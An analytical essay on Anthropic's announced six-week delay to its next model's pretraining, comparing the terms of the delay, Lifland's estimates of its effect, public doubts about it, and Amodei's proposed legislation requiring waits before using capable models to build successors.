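On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay with a minimum length and a condition for extending it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes proposals for American legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. No particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

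This is a later-of clause without a long-stop date. The announcement also included simpler terms:

| What Anthropic is holding back | Kind of term | When it may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Later-of | In January, or later if the company is not satisfied |
| General release of new frontier models | Condition | When the filters that detect misuse have improved |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Condition | After more testing |
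| Use of each new frontier model to research better models | Fixed period | 14 days after training |

The minimum commits Anthropic to some delay that outsiders can in principle check, though they would have to know when it had really intended to start. If Anthropic had promised only to wait until it was satisfied, it could have declared itself satisfied the next day. The condition lets the company wait longer than the minimum if the work goes badly.

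But a six-week pause may delay dangerous capabilities very little. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pause in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The delay would be longer if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period of fastest progress, because the wait would recur with every new model. Based on a model, Lifland estimates that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

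Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. His estimate is compatible with Lifland's, because Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors, while Lifland asks how much later the danger arrives. Treaty drafters should ask Lifland's question, since a long ban on the largest training runs may achieve little if developers can make progress in other ways.

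Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose the deception. A third pointed to sacrifices that would be odd in a publicity exercise, including the transfer of many researchers to safety work. Rojas puts the latest transfer at more than 100 technical staff, after dozens had moved in earlier months. This is fair evidence that Anthropic is serious, but it doesn't show what the company would have done in November without the announcement.

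By early December, too little time had passed for either kind of error to become apparent. If Anthropic starts in January, outsiders will know that the minimum has passed, but for evidence that security and alignment have improved enough, they will have to rely on the company and whatever its embedded evaluators can publish. Anthropic chose the minimum, set the standard and will judge whether the standard has been met. It has a commercial reason to decide quickly that it has, whereas an exclusive project judging whether others could safely enter the field would have a reason to keep deciding that they could not.

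The case otherwise has only a limited resemblance to an exclusive right, because Anthropic has restrained only itself, for a matter of weeks, and its rivals may continue. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland disagrees, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

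Amodei's proposed legislation would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and would let a qualified public agency lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's own delay also combines a fixed minimum with an open-ended extension, but the company controls the extension. Lifland projects that the 60 to 90 days alone would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He also supports giving the government power to block dangerous training and releases, but expects people to contest its decisions because the science of assessing AI risk is not yet good enough to settle them.
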